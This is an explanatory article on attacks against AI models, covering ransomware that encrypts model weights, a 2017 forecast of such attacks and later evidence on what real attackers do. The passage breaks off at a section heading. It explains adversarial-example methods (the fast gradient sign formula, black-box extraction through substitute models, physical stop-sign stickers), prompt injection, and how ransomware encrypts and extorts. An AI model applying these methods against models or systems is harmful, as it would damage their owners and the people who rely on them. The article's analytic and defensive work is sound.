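# Ransomware and other malware against AI models: the forecasts, the recorded attacks and what an attack involves

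## What it means to attack an AI model

An attack on an AI model is a deliberate attempt to steal, alter or disable a program whose behaviour comes from numbers learned from data. These numbers, called weights, are stored in ordinary computer files, which an intruder with access can copy, change, delete or encrypt. Such attacks can involve ransomware, a type of malware (software written to harm or misuse a computer system) that makes files unusable and demands payment for their return. Other attacks work through the data a model learns from or the text it reads, without touching the files. In December 2017, a developer at the security company Acronis forecast that criminal attacks on machine learning were months away. The first publicly reported ransomware for encrypting model files was ENCFORGE, which Clark (2026) described in *JADEPUFFER evolves* in July 2026.

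### The parts of a deployed AI system

Suppose a company that installs and repairs boilers runs a support assistant on its website. To build it, the company downloaded a language model whose weights are public and fine-tuned it, meaning that it trained the model further on several years of its own repair tickets. The result is a weights file. Eight billion weights at two bytes each take up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. During training, the engineers saved checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular points, so that they could go back if a run went wrong. The tickets are the training data, and they contain customers' names, addresses and complaints.

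The assistant also needs facts that change, such as this month's price for a pump, and retraining it for each new price list would be impractical. So the engineers split the manuals and price lists into passages, convert each passage into a list of numbers and store these lists in a vector index. When a customer asks about an error code, software finds the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question and gives them to the model along with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

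The model runs inside serving software, which loads the weights, receives questions from the website and returns answers. This software holds credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, for the customer database, the cloud storage and perhaps a paid outside service. If the assistant can also book a visit or issue a refund, it is an AI agent, meaning a language model that acts through connected tools.

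An AI model is one component of a larger system, and security researchers distinguish between the two. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme for reporting AI security incidents. It adopts the OECD's definition of an AI system partly because that definition separates the system from the model inside it. A report can then state whether an attacker exploited the model's mathematics or the software around it.

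The repair depends on whether the flaw is in the software or in the learning itself. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, noted that a programming error in TensorFlow, a widely used library for building models, fits easily into CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Academics knew about flaws in the learning algorithms, but there was no comparable channel for informing the people running the systems. The boiler company can patch its serving software in an evening, but its defences against weaknesses in learning are less certain. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, describe many of the available defences as empirical and limited, adopted because they seem to work and without proof that they do.

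### How ransomware encrypts and extorts

In an ordinary ransomware attack, the attacker first gets into the network through a stolen password, a deceptive email or an unpatched server. At the boiler company the way in could be a receptionist's laptop with no connection to the assistant. The malware then spreads to other machines. *Data Encrypted for Impact* (2019), an entry in a catalogue of attackers' methods that the US non-profit MITRE still updates, describes malware that spreads by itself, using valid accounts, stolen passwords and shared Windows folders. Some of it also encrypts whole virtual machines or files in cloud storage. A program that has a file open can block the file's encryption, so the Conti ransomware first used a standard Windows component to release such files.

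The encryption itself combines two kinds of cipher. A symmetric cipher such as AES or ChaCha20 uses one key, k, for both directions. It turns a file P into an unreadable file C, and the same key turns C back into P:

C = E(k, P) and P = D(k, C)

Symmetric ciphers are fast enough to encrypt terabytes, but the key k has to be on the victim's machine during encryption, and anyone who finds it there can decrypt the files. Public-key ciphers such as RSA avoid this by encrypting with a public key and decrypting with a separate private key. They are far too slow for large files, but a 256-bit symmetric key is only 32 bytes long. The malware therefore generates a random k, encrypts the file with it, encrypts k with the attacker's public key, stores the encrypted copy of k and erases the unencrypted one. The private key never leaves the attacker. According to MITRE, Conti used a different 256-bit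 AES key for every file and a different 4096-bit RSA public key for every victim, so one victim's private key would not decrypt another's files.

The victim cannot feasibly find k by guessing. A 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values, about 1.2 × 10^77, and a billion computers each testing a billion keys a second would need around 2 × 10^51 years to try half of them. Breaking the encryption that protects k is also impractical. If that encryption uses a 2048-bit RSA key, recovering the private key means splitting a 617-digit number into its two prime factors, and no publicly known method can do that in any practical time on existing computers.

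Having an old, unencrypted copy of one file doesn't help the victim decrypt the others either. The boiler company may well have such a copy, since it downloaded its base model from a public site. ChaCha20, and AES in its counter mode, combine the original file P with a stream of random-looking bits S to produce the encrypted file C = P ⊕ S, where ⊕ flips each bit of P for which the matching bit of S is 1. Somebody who has both P and C can compute S, but S can't decrypt any other file as long as the attacker uses a new stream for each one.

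Most free recoveries depend on attackers' mistakes. Early versions of the BlackByte ransomware used a common key, and the Mac malware XCSSET encrypted files with a fixed one, so an analyst who extracts the key once may be able to help every victim. But if the attacker fails to save or transmit the key, the data is gone for good, even if the victim pays.

Large files such as model weights take longer to encrypt, so ransomware developers long ago began encrypting only parts of them. RansomHub can skip content at regular intervals. In MITRE's example, it encrypts one megabyte and skips the next three. On the boiler company's 16-gigabyte weights file, that would mean encrypting only 4 gigabytes, spread throughout the file.

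Whether a ransomware program would encrypt a model's weights depends on how it picks its files. MITRE describes the typical targets as office documents, PDFs, pictures, audio, video and source code. XCSSET ignored anything over 500 megabytes, so it would have skipped the weights. Conti skipped only a few types of Windows program and shortcut file, so it would have encrypted any model within its reach. A company could therefore lose a model to ransomware that wasn't designed to attack models.

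Finally, the attackers leave a ransom note, usually a text file in each folder, though some groups change the desktop wallpaper or send the note to every printer in the building. If the only threat is the loss of the files, the attack is called single extortion, and a victim with good backups can refuse to pay. Attackers therefore try to destroy the backups too, which is why MITRE advises keeping them off the system. Some attackers also copy the data before encrypting it and threaten to publish the copy, which the *#StopRansomware Guide* from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, calls double extortion. Others now skip the encryption and only threaten to publish. Backups can restore the files but cannot stop a leak, as TechTarget notes in its explanation of double extortion. For the boiler company, a leak of the repair tickets would probably be more dangerous than a leak of the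 weights, because the tickets contain customers' home addresses and the weights mean little to customers.

### What the victim loses

Security specialists sort attacks by the property that the victim loses: confidentiality, integrity or availability. In plainer words these are secrecy, correctness and access.

Secrecy is lost when somebody copies the weights, the tickets or the index. The originals stay in place, so the company may not notice. Model extraction is a form of theft that requires no break-in, in which an outsider asks the assistant a great many questions and trains a second model on the answers. Theft can also lead to a worse attack, because an attacker who has the weights can study the model at leisure and design inputs against it. Vassilev and colleagues use the term white-box for attacks made with full knowledge of the system.

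An attack on correctness leaves the assistant running but makes it give answers that suit the attacker. An intruder might edit the weights or poison the training data with false tickets. Prompt injection needs less access, because the attacker only has to plant text where the model will read it, such as in an emailed complaint, and the model treats the text as an instruction. Attackers can also use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Such damage can last a long time. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020, data last revised in 2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, warns that business processes can look fine after an attacker has altered them.

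A company loses access to its model when an attacker encrypts or deletes the files, and it soon notices. An attacker can also disrupt access more subtly, for example by sending the model inputs that take an excessive amount of computing to process.

One method can cause several of these losses. Vassilev and colleagues list prompt injection through planted text under all three headings (they write "privacy" where other security specialists write "confidentiality"), and double extortion deprives the victim of both secrecy and access. Their taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary cybersecurity, so its availability attacks do not include ransomware that encrypts a weights file. MITRE also counts the destruction of AI systems and their data. Its broader scope is more useful to victims, who lose the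 model in either case.

### Four relations between malware and AI

News reports about "AI malware" can mean any of four things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the others.

Criminals may use AI to write malicious code, draft deceptive emails or run a break-in, including against victims who own no AI. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 release of its general catalogue of attackers' methods added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. AI assistance alone does not make that breach an attack on a model.

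A model file can also carry malware. Some model file formats can hold executable code as well as numbers, and the code runs when somebody opens the file. If the boiler company had downloaded its base model from an impostor, the harm would have been to the computer that loaded it, and the model itself might still have worked perfectly.

In other attacks, the AI system is the target. The attacker wants its weights, checkpoints, training data or index, or wants to keep the owner from using them. The 2017 forecast was about this kind of attack.

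An attacker can also use the AI system to get at something else, and may leave the model itself untouched. The boiler company's serving software holds the password to the customer database, and the company's agent can issue refunds. MITRE describes intruders moving through vector databases, training pipelines and stores of models, and notes that agents commonly have more permissions than a standard user account.

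A single attack can fall under several of these. In the ENCFORGE case, according to Clark, an AI agent broke in through software for building AI applications and brought ransomware aimed at model files, so AI was the tool, the way in and the intended target.

### How strong the evidence is

Reports of attacks on AI also differ in how much they prove. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced three labels to mark the difference. A technique is "Feasible" if it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" if it has worked in an authorised exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" if a hostile actor has used it in a real incident. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that users of the catalogue can now filter by these labels to tell emerging threats from mature ones. A scale for individual cases needs one more level, for attackers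 caught attacking a decoy system.

| Grade of evidence | Who attacks | What they attack | Nearest MITRE label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept | Researchers | A model or system in a laboratory | Feasible |
| Researchers' test on a live product | Researchers | A product that customers use | Demonstrated |
| Capture in a honeypot | Real attackers | A decoy set up to record them | None |
| Recorded incident | Real attackers | A system in real use, with public documentation | Realized |

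An attack caught by a honeypot, or decoy system, is better evidence of criminal intent than any laboratory result, because the attackers acted on their own initiative. It is weak evidence of harm, because a decoy has no customers and its operators have no reason to pay. It therefore can't show whether the same attack on a real system would have made money.

The labels also apply to techniques rather than to individual cases. MITRE correctly marks the gathering of publicly available AI files as "Realized", but an attacker who has only downloaded a public model has not yet harmed anyone. Bieringer and colleagues count an event as an AI security incident only if it affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and also leads to harm, such as injury, damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A recorded incident in the table must involve a hostile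 attack on a system in real use, whether or not anyone has established the damage.

Counts of "AI incidents" are a poor measure of attacks on AI models. A table by Bieringer and colleagues, updated to July 2026, gives more than 16,600 entries for the OECD's monitor, the largest collection listed, but the monitor mixes security cases with ethical failures that involved no attacker and crimes that merely used AI. Most such databases draw on press articles rather than reports from victims. Some victims report only in private. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), a MITRE research centre, describes a scheme in which trusted contributors share anonymised data on real incidents with one another. An attack known only to those contributors would not count as a recorded incident, so the public record gives a minimum number of attacks.

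## The 2017 forecast that criminals would attack AI within months

Sergey Ulasen, then director of development at Acronis, made the forecast in *Ransomware attacks on AI algorithms*, an article SecurityBrief published on 11 December 2017. Acronis sells backup software and had recently added Active Protection, which uses machine learning to recognise ransomware. The company planned to spend at least $10 million over three years on AI-enabled defences against ransomware, according to Enterprise Storage Forum's *Acronis Uses AI to Guard Backups Against Ransomware*. Ulasen therefore knew the subject from daily work, and his employer stood to gain if readers took the danger seriously.

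### Ulasen's argument

Ulasen first argues that cyberthreat technology develops at least as fast as machine learning. He cites WannaCry and NotPetya, two malware outbreaks that spread around the world in 2017 and encrypted data on ordinary Windows computers. They are good evidence that malware was getting better at spreading, but neither involved an attack on a machine-learning model.

He then describes a weakness in the algorithms, most of which "are trained not to understand information, but to recognize the right answers". An attacker who knows this can deceive them by poisoning the training data or by giving the finished model an input that leads it to a wrong decision. His main examples are a picture of a panda that a program took for another animal and a stop sign that computer vision did not recognise. He warns that a self-driving car that missed such a sign would probably drive straight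 through the junction.

Publishing these weaknesses helps scientists repair them, but it also teaches criminals about them. Ulasen thinks only a lack of computing resources still holds criminals back. He concludes that real ransomware attacks will happen soon, because researchers have already described the stop-sign attack.

Ulasen says he has no real cases to present, only "desk experiments" on images and similar tricks with chatbots. He expects the "relevance" of the risks to become a problem within months, but does not say how many months or what event would count. If the event is ransomware built to attack AI models, it took about 103 months, until Clark's report on ENCFORGE in July 2026.

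### How a tiny change fools a model

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, published the panda picture along with a fast method for making such images and an explanation of why it works. Their explanation is easiest to follow in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

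Suppose that the inputs are the 10,000 pixels of a small grey picture, each a number from 0 for black to 1 for white. A negative score means "panda" and a positive one means "gibbon". An attacker who knows the weights can brighten every pixel with a positive weight by ε = 0.01 and darken every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. People would hardly notice a change of one hundredth of the range from black to white. But every one of the 10,000 changes pushes the score upwards, and if the average absolute weight is 0.05, the total is

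0.01 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 5

A picture that scored −2.5 now scores +2.5. If the model turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, the probability of "gibbon" rises from about 8% to about 92%.

Random noise of the same strength would barely change the score, because the increases and decreases it causes would mostly cancel out. If all the weights had the same absolute size, a typical random change would move the score by about 0.05, a hundredth of the change the attacker achieves. This is why a model can handle a grainy photograph well and still fail on a picture that looks cleaner to a person.

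In general, the score moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of inputs. A bigger picture therefore lets the attacker move the score further, even though no single pixel changes by more than ε. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that neural networks are easy to fool because engineers design them to behave in fairly linear ways so that they are easy to train. Researchers had previously suspected the opposite, that networks were vulnerable because they were extremely nonlinear.

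A neural network has many layers, so the attacker cannot simply read off which pixels to brighten. The attacker uses the loss instead, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the picture. The gradient of the loss shows, for each pixel, whether brightening it would make the answer more wrong or less wrong. The fast gradient sign method keeps only the direction for each pixel and moves all of them by the same amount:

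x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original picture, x' the altered one, θ the model's weights, y the correct label and J the loss. To make the model give a particular wrong answer t, the attacker computes the loss for t and subtracts the step instead of adding it, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains. Either calculation takes one backward pass through the network.

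In the panda example, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked GoogLeNet, an image classifier, with ε = 0.007, which matches the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can store. A University of Washington lecture gives the model's confidence as 57.7% for "panda" before the change and 99.3% for "gibbon" after it. The baboon in Ulasen's article is therefore a mistake, but it doesn't affect his argument. The method also worked on handwritten digits, a simpler task. With ε = 0.25, a much more visible change, one shallow classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images.

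These results support Ulasen's point that models find right answers without understanding. Goodfellow and his colleagues had compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, which looks convincing only from the places where visitors usually stand. However, they had full access to the models they fooled, which a criminal would often lack.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues showed a way round this problem in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). Their attacker sees only the labels that the target model returns. The attacker starts with a few pictures, such as ten examples of each handwritten digit, asks the target to label them and trains a substitute model on those labels. The attacker then uses the substitute's gradients to make new pictures for the target to label, and repeats the process until the substitute classifies images in much the same way as the target. This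 is a form of model extraction. Finally, the attacker uses the substitute's known weights to make adversarial examples and sends them to the target.

The model hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of these examples, the one hosted by Amazon 96.19% and the one hosted by Google 88.94%. The researchers harmed nobody because they had created all three models in their own accounts, but they showed that keeping the weights secret is not enough to protect a model from attack.

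### What the stop-sign experiments tested

Papernot and his co-authors also altered a digital photograph of a stop sign so that a network read it as a yield sign. They did not alter a real sign. A physical attack is harder, because a car's camera sees the sign from changing distances and angles, and a printer can't reproduce every colour.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues designed their changes to survive these conditions (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). Their algorithm searched for one pattern that would fool the model across many photographs and simulated views of a sign. It also penalised colours that a printer could not produce and confined the changes to chosen areas of the sign. One version used black and white stickers that could pass for graffiti.

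The team built two classifiers, LISA-CNN, trained on American signs, and GTSRB-CNN, trained on German signs with American stop signs substituted. For the moving tests, the researchers mounted a smartphone on a car and filmed the sign as they drove towards it on a straight track, starting about 250 feet away and reaching up to 20 mph. They checked every tenth frame. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the wrong answer they had chosen, which was a speed limit of 45 for LISA-CNN and 80 for GTSRB-CNN.

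| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Success in stationary tests | Success in frames from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers in an abstract pattern | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.67% | Not reported |
| Stickers in an abstract pattern | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The researchers knew everything about the models when they achieved these high rates, and they cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled the picture. When they cropped less carefully in a later check, the sticker attack's average success rate fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. A person drove the car that carried the phone, and the classifier's output never determined whether a vehicle stopped.

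The cropping matters because a classifier only labels a picture, while a car needs a detector, which must first find the sign in a busy street scene. In October 2017, two months before Ulasen's article, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) tested two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on images and videos of the altered signs. Both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. The box a detector draws around a sign shifts slightly each time, and Lu and colleagues suspected that this disrupts the pattern.

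They limited their claim with the word "currently", and the gap soon narrowed. The researchers who made the stickers adapted their attack to detectors. Their Robohub article, *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, reports that both YOLO and Faster R-CNN missed the sign until the camera was 3 to 4 feet away, which is too late for a car to brake.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, using altered speed-limit signs. If the claim is right, nobody had publicly carried out such an attack when Ulasen described the danger at the junction.

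The most thorough test on cars sold to the public suggests that the danger was real but inconsistent. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether published attacks could hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers, although some attacks worked every time on particular functions of particular cars.

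One likely reason is that many commercial systems remember a sign until the car has passed it. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to work at every moment when the system could detect it. If an attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each of 20 such moments, it hides the sign throughout only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). The memory helps an attack that uses a fake sign, because the system needs to detect the sign only once. When Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, some attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeeded 6.6% of the time or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

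### The missing step to ransomware

Ulasen's prediction of "real attacks by the same ransomware" would not follow even if the stickers had made every car in 2017 miss stop signs. Ulasen does not explain who would pay, or for what. A ransomware gang can demand payment because it has something to give back. Someone who fools a classifier with stickers has nothing to return, because the owner still has the weights intact and the model answers correctly as soon as somebody peels off the stickers.

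Extortion could fill the gap in his argument. An attacker could demand money to stop sabotaging a model, much as criminals demand money to stop flooding a website with traffic. For this to work, the attack would have to be reliable, repeatable and hard to fix, and the victim would have to believe that paying would end it. The stop-sign experiments did not establish any of these conditions for a commercial system.

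Adversarial examples could more plausibly help ordinary ransomware get past a malware detector. Such a detector is also a classifier, sorting programs into harmless and malicious, and Papernot and colleagues list disguised malware among the possible uses of their attack. Ulasen himself describes a cruder version of the trick, in which attackers regularly re-encrypt the body of a malicious program so that antivirus software looking for a known signature no longer recognises it. But attackers who fool a detector this way are trying to reach the victim's other files, and they don't demand a ransom for the AI model.

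Ulasen's article also omits a much simpler way to hold a model for ransom: using ordinary ransomware such as Conti to encrypt the weights along with the other files. An attacker needs no gradients, stickers or knowledge of machine learning to do this.

His remark about computing resources is doubtful for a similar reason. The fast gradient sign method needs one backward pass per picture, and Papernot's team attacked models hosted by large companies by querying them for labels. Computing power does matter against a defended model. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), published ten months before Ulasen's article, warned that attackers with more computing power could easily break even specialised defences. But the bigger obstacle for most criminals was probably that they had no way to earn money from a misread stop sign, while ordinary ransomware was already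 profitable.

A stronger argument, which doesn't need the stop signs, is that criminals go after valuable things they can reach. As companies use models for payments, medical care and security, the models become more valuable and more people gain access to them, so attacks should follow even if nobody can yet say which kind. Microsoft's *Six Security Considerations for Machine Learning Solutions* (2023) makes roughly this case, saying that such attacks were "not common today" but expecting them to become more common as the technology spread. Some early support came from areas where people already profited from fooling a model, such as spam, where the sender profits directly from each message that gets through. In Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models*, a speaker at a Microsoft presentation cited attackers working around spam filters and content moderation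 as proof that attacks on machine learning were already happening.

This version of the argument is convincing that criminals would turn to attacking AI, but it gives no reason to expect this within months. It also depends on how AI models compare with other targets, which Ulasen never addresses. A valuable model can remain a poor target for a long time if criminals can earn more, with less effort, from accounting files on another server.

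### Whether his defences would have worked

Ulasen recommends training only on data from trusted sources. This is sensible advice against poisoning, but not against a sticker applied after training. It is also hard to follow strictly. Acronis itself learned from data on its customers' computers, and Ulasen acknowledges that an attacker who learned how the algorithm worked could send it false information.

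He also advises cleaning the data, and claims that smoothing images before training will reduce the probability of a poisoning attack "to zero". This is too strong, and he gives no experiment to support it. Smoothing might remove faint patterns that an attacker has added to the pixels, but it wouldn't correct false labels, such as pictures of stop signs labelled as speed limits. Attackers can also adapt to a known filter. OpenAI reported that every defence it had tested blocked one kind of attack but left another open to an attacker who knew about the defence.

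Acronis trained a new model every day and compared its accuracy with that of earlier ones. Ulasen says that such monitoring will not prevent an attack but will save the company from its consequences. It can catch crude poisoning that makes the model worse at everything, but it is of little use against adversarial examples, which leave the model unchanged. In one experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, a simple model that told handwritten 3s from 7s made errors on 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of altered ones, so monitoring its accuracy on ordinary images alone would not have revealed the problem.

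His last suggestion is dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it does not depend too much on any of them. Ulasen expects this to keep the network working "even if a certain number of neurons fail", but an adversarial example is an input that misleads a network whose neurons are all working. Goodfellow's team had found in 2014 that dropout gave no significant protection against adversarial examples, and OpenAI repeated the point in February 2017, so this advice was out of date when Ulasen published it.

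Adversarial training, which Ulasen does not mention, had a better record. Engineers make adversarial examples and train the model to label them correctly. In the 2014 experiments, this cut one network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. But when the network did make an error, its average confidence was still 81.4%. OpenAI also found that adversarial training worked partly by hiding useful gradients from the attacker, who could get round this by building a substitute model.

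### Forecasts by McAfee, Gartner and Malwarebytes

Other forecasters often group attacks on AI with attacks that use AI. Raj Samani, chief scientist at the security company McAfee, predicted both in SC Magazine's *Criminals look to machine-learning to mount cyber attacks*. He expected machine learning to help criminals write deceptive emails in their victims' own languages. He also expected criminals to try harder to find and disrupt the machine-learning models that defenders use. Criminals have a motive for this second kind of attack that is missing from Ulasen's forecast, because disabling a detector can let them get malware past it.

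In October 2019, the research company Gartner made a forecast entirely about attacks on AI. According to Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), Gartner predicted that 30% of all AI cyberattacks through 2022 would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples. This is a share of an unknown total, so three such attacks out of ten would have fulfilled the forecast as well as 3,000 out of 10,000. The sentence Microsoft quotes also does not define an "AI cyberattack".

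In a Gartner survey cited in VentureBeat's *Adversarial attacks on AI models are rising*, 41% of organisations reported some kind of AI security incident. Insiders compromising data accounted for 60% of the incidents, and malicious attacks on AI infrastructure for 27%. Neither figure gives the share of attacks that used the three methods in the forecast, so the survey does not establish whether the forecast was right either.

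In June 2019, Adam Kujawa, director of the research laboratory at the security company Malwarebytes, was worried about ransomware that would use AI to evade defences and get deep into networks, and about software that would search social media for people to deceive (Warner, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence Is About to Make Ransomware Hack Attacks Even Scarier*). He thought "something" of the kind was very likely by the end of 2020. Unlike Ulasen, he gave a date that readers could check, but he was not predicting attacks on AI models.

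## Why recorded attacks lagged behind the laboratory, 2018 to 2024

Ulasen expected ransomware attacks on machine-learning models within months, but none appeared in the public record for years. Meanwhile, researchers kept publishing new ways to fool models. Some of the earliest doubts about this research came from within the field. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argued that papers on defending models had mostly studied "toy games" with no connection to a specific security problem. Ian Goodfellow, whose team had made the panda picture, co-wrote the paper.

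### Attackers who need no disguise

In the usual laboratory game, the attacker receives a picture that the model classifies correctly and may change each pixel only slightly. The defender wins if the model still classifies the picture correctly. Gilmer and colleagues cite 70 works that treat success in games like this as an improvement in security. They ask which attackers would face such a limit outside a laboratory, and sort attackers by what they are free to do.

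| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that nobody could detect | The altered panda picture |
| A given input, with any changes that preserve its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match |
| Any input that seems genuine to a person | A television advertisement with a hidden command for a voice assistant |
| Any input that carries the content the attacker needs | A malicious program that must still work |
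| Anything at all | A command to a voice assistant when nobody is listening |

The boxing match is the most convincing example because pirates really do try to stream pay-per-view fights past software that compares streams with the copyrighted original. The viewers are on the pirate's side and will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border, so the pirate has no reason to hide the changes from them. Some pirates film a television screen. A defence that works only when each pixel changes by less than a hundredth of its range is no use against such changes.

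The voice assistant is a weaker example, as Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker needs to disguise the command only if someone is in the room to hear it, and the disguise is pointless if the device then says aloud that it has unlocked the door.

In laboratory tests, the defender also has to move first and withstand every attack devised afterwards. A company fighting pirates can often wait, collect the tricks they use and retrain its model on them. This works until the pirates adapt their tricks to the new model.

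Ivan Evtimov, who had helped to design the stop-sign stickers, reached a similar view after a period at Microsoft. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes attacks that Evtimov, Cui and colleagues developed with full access to deployed AI systems with millions of users. The flaws they found were often in the ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, the next had to process an input it could not handle reliably.

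Even when Evtimov and colleagues knew every software component and all of a model's weights, their attacks seldom worked on the first attempt. A system can therefore gain a lot of protection by blocking anyone who has sent several suspicious inputs. The researchers concluded that much less sophisticated attacks were more likely than adversarial examples and just as hard to stop. Because the attackers in this work were researchers, it is better evidence of the systems' weaknesses than of what criminals were doing.

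### The computer around the model

In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, the security writer Bruce Schneier argues that most attackers will break into the computer running a model rather than attack the model mathematically. One of his examples is a 3D-printed turtle that a model identified as a gun from every angle. Making such an object takes expertise, but an intruder on the system could get the same result by swapping the labels "turtle" and "gun". Hardening the model against adversarial examples would not prevent this, because the model would tell the two objects apart as well as before.

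The same reasoning applies to theft. To steal the boiler company's model by extraction, a thief would have to send the assistant many thousands of questions. But if the server has an unpatched flaw, it is easier to break in and copy the 16-gigabyte file, which also gives the thief the original model.

Schneier bases his argument on the history of cryptography. Academics have broken many ciphers, but except in special cases, people who want to read encrypted messages attack the software, the computer or the user. Similarly, most free recoveries from ransomware depend on the attacker's mistakes.

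He also sees a limit to the analogy. Attacking a model through its normal interface is safer than breaking into a network, because the attacker only uses the system as its owner intended, and it may scale better than hacking computers one at a time. These advantages would matter most to someone like a spammer, who can try a trick on millions of messages at little risk, and less to an extortionist, who needs control over something the victim wants back.

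### What 28 organisations worried about

Companies were meanwhile doing very little to protect their models. For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations on behalf of Microsoft. They spoke to each organisation's developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were the same person in some smaller organisations. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Only five of the 28 claimed a working knowledge of attacks on models, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

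The interviewers asked each organisation which attack would affect it most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model theft and two chose adversarial examples. The interviewers suspected that poisoning ranked first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post racist messages. Nobody chose physical adversarial examples such as the stop-sign stickers, perhaps because none of the organisations made cars or drones. Nobody chose attacks through software dependencies either, although Schneier's argument implies that they should rank near the top.

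One security analyst interviewed for the study called attacks on models "futuristic" and said that the organisation's main threats were deceptive emails and malware. Defenders may have been seeing only ordinary attacks and spending their money accordingly, or they may have been missing attacks on models, which the security engineers interviewed mostly could not detect. The study therefore measured what people feared and how well they had prepared, but it provides little evidence of how often they were attacked. Its sample was also unusual, with ten cybersecurity companies and no start-ups.

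### Phishing pages, spam and a contest

At a July 2022 seminar on machine learning security, participants from industry repeatedly told academics that real attackers guess. These discussions led to *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), by a team that included researchers at Meta and Norton. The team first checked the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples or by attackers using gradients.

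Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning detector looks for phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 samples, which human experts had to check. The researchers report that the vast majority of the phishing pages among them were unlike anything in the training data. They looked closely at a small number of the others and found tricks that had been around for decades. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* comes with screenshots of 100 "evasive" pages.

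This is direct evidence that criminals get phishing pages past AI, or close to it, without advanced mathematics. It is weaker evidence that none of them uses gradients, because the researchers examined pages that had left the detector uncertain. A well-made adversarial example can leave a model confident in a wrong answer, as the panda picture did, and a phishing page that did this would have passed the detector without being sent for human checking.

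The second case study is Facebook's spam detection system, which has several layers. The early layers block attacks on a large scale, including attempts to learn about the system by sending it many test messages. Each layer mixes machine learning with other methods, and deep learning is most useful at the bottom, which few events reach. Because the system also delays its response and combines information from different layers, a spammer whose message disappears can't easily tell which part of the system caught it, or whether changing a particular word helped. This makes it much harder to train a substitute model on the system's outputs, as Papernot's team had done with models that returned a label for every picture.

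The third case study is a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector without seeing how it worked. The organisers ranked the teams by how few queries they sent to the detector. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608, but the third-placed team was the first to submit its solution and the winner was the last. Both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. Researchers usually judge an attack by the number of queries it needs, and by that measure the winner's attack was almost twice as efficient. A criminal who has to pay for people's time might well prefer the third-placed team's attack because it was ready sooner.

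Researchers rarely report such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences held between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none of the 88 counted human work. Readers could learn whether an attack was possible but would struggle to judge whether it was worthwhile for a criminal.

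The paper's title overstates its evidence. On the last slides of their conference talk, the researchers asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

### Who can reach a model

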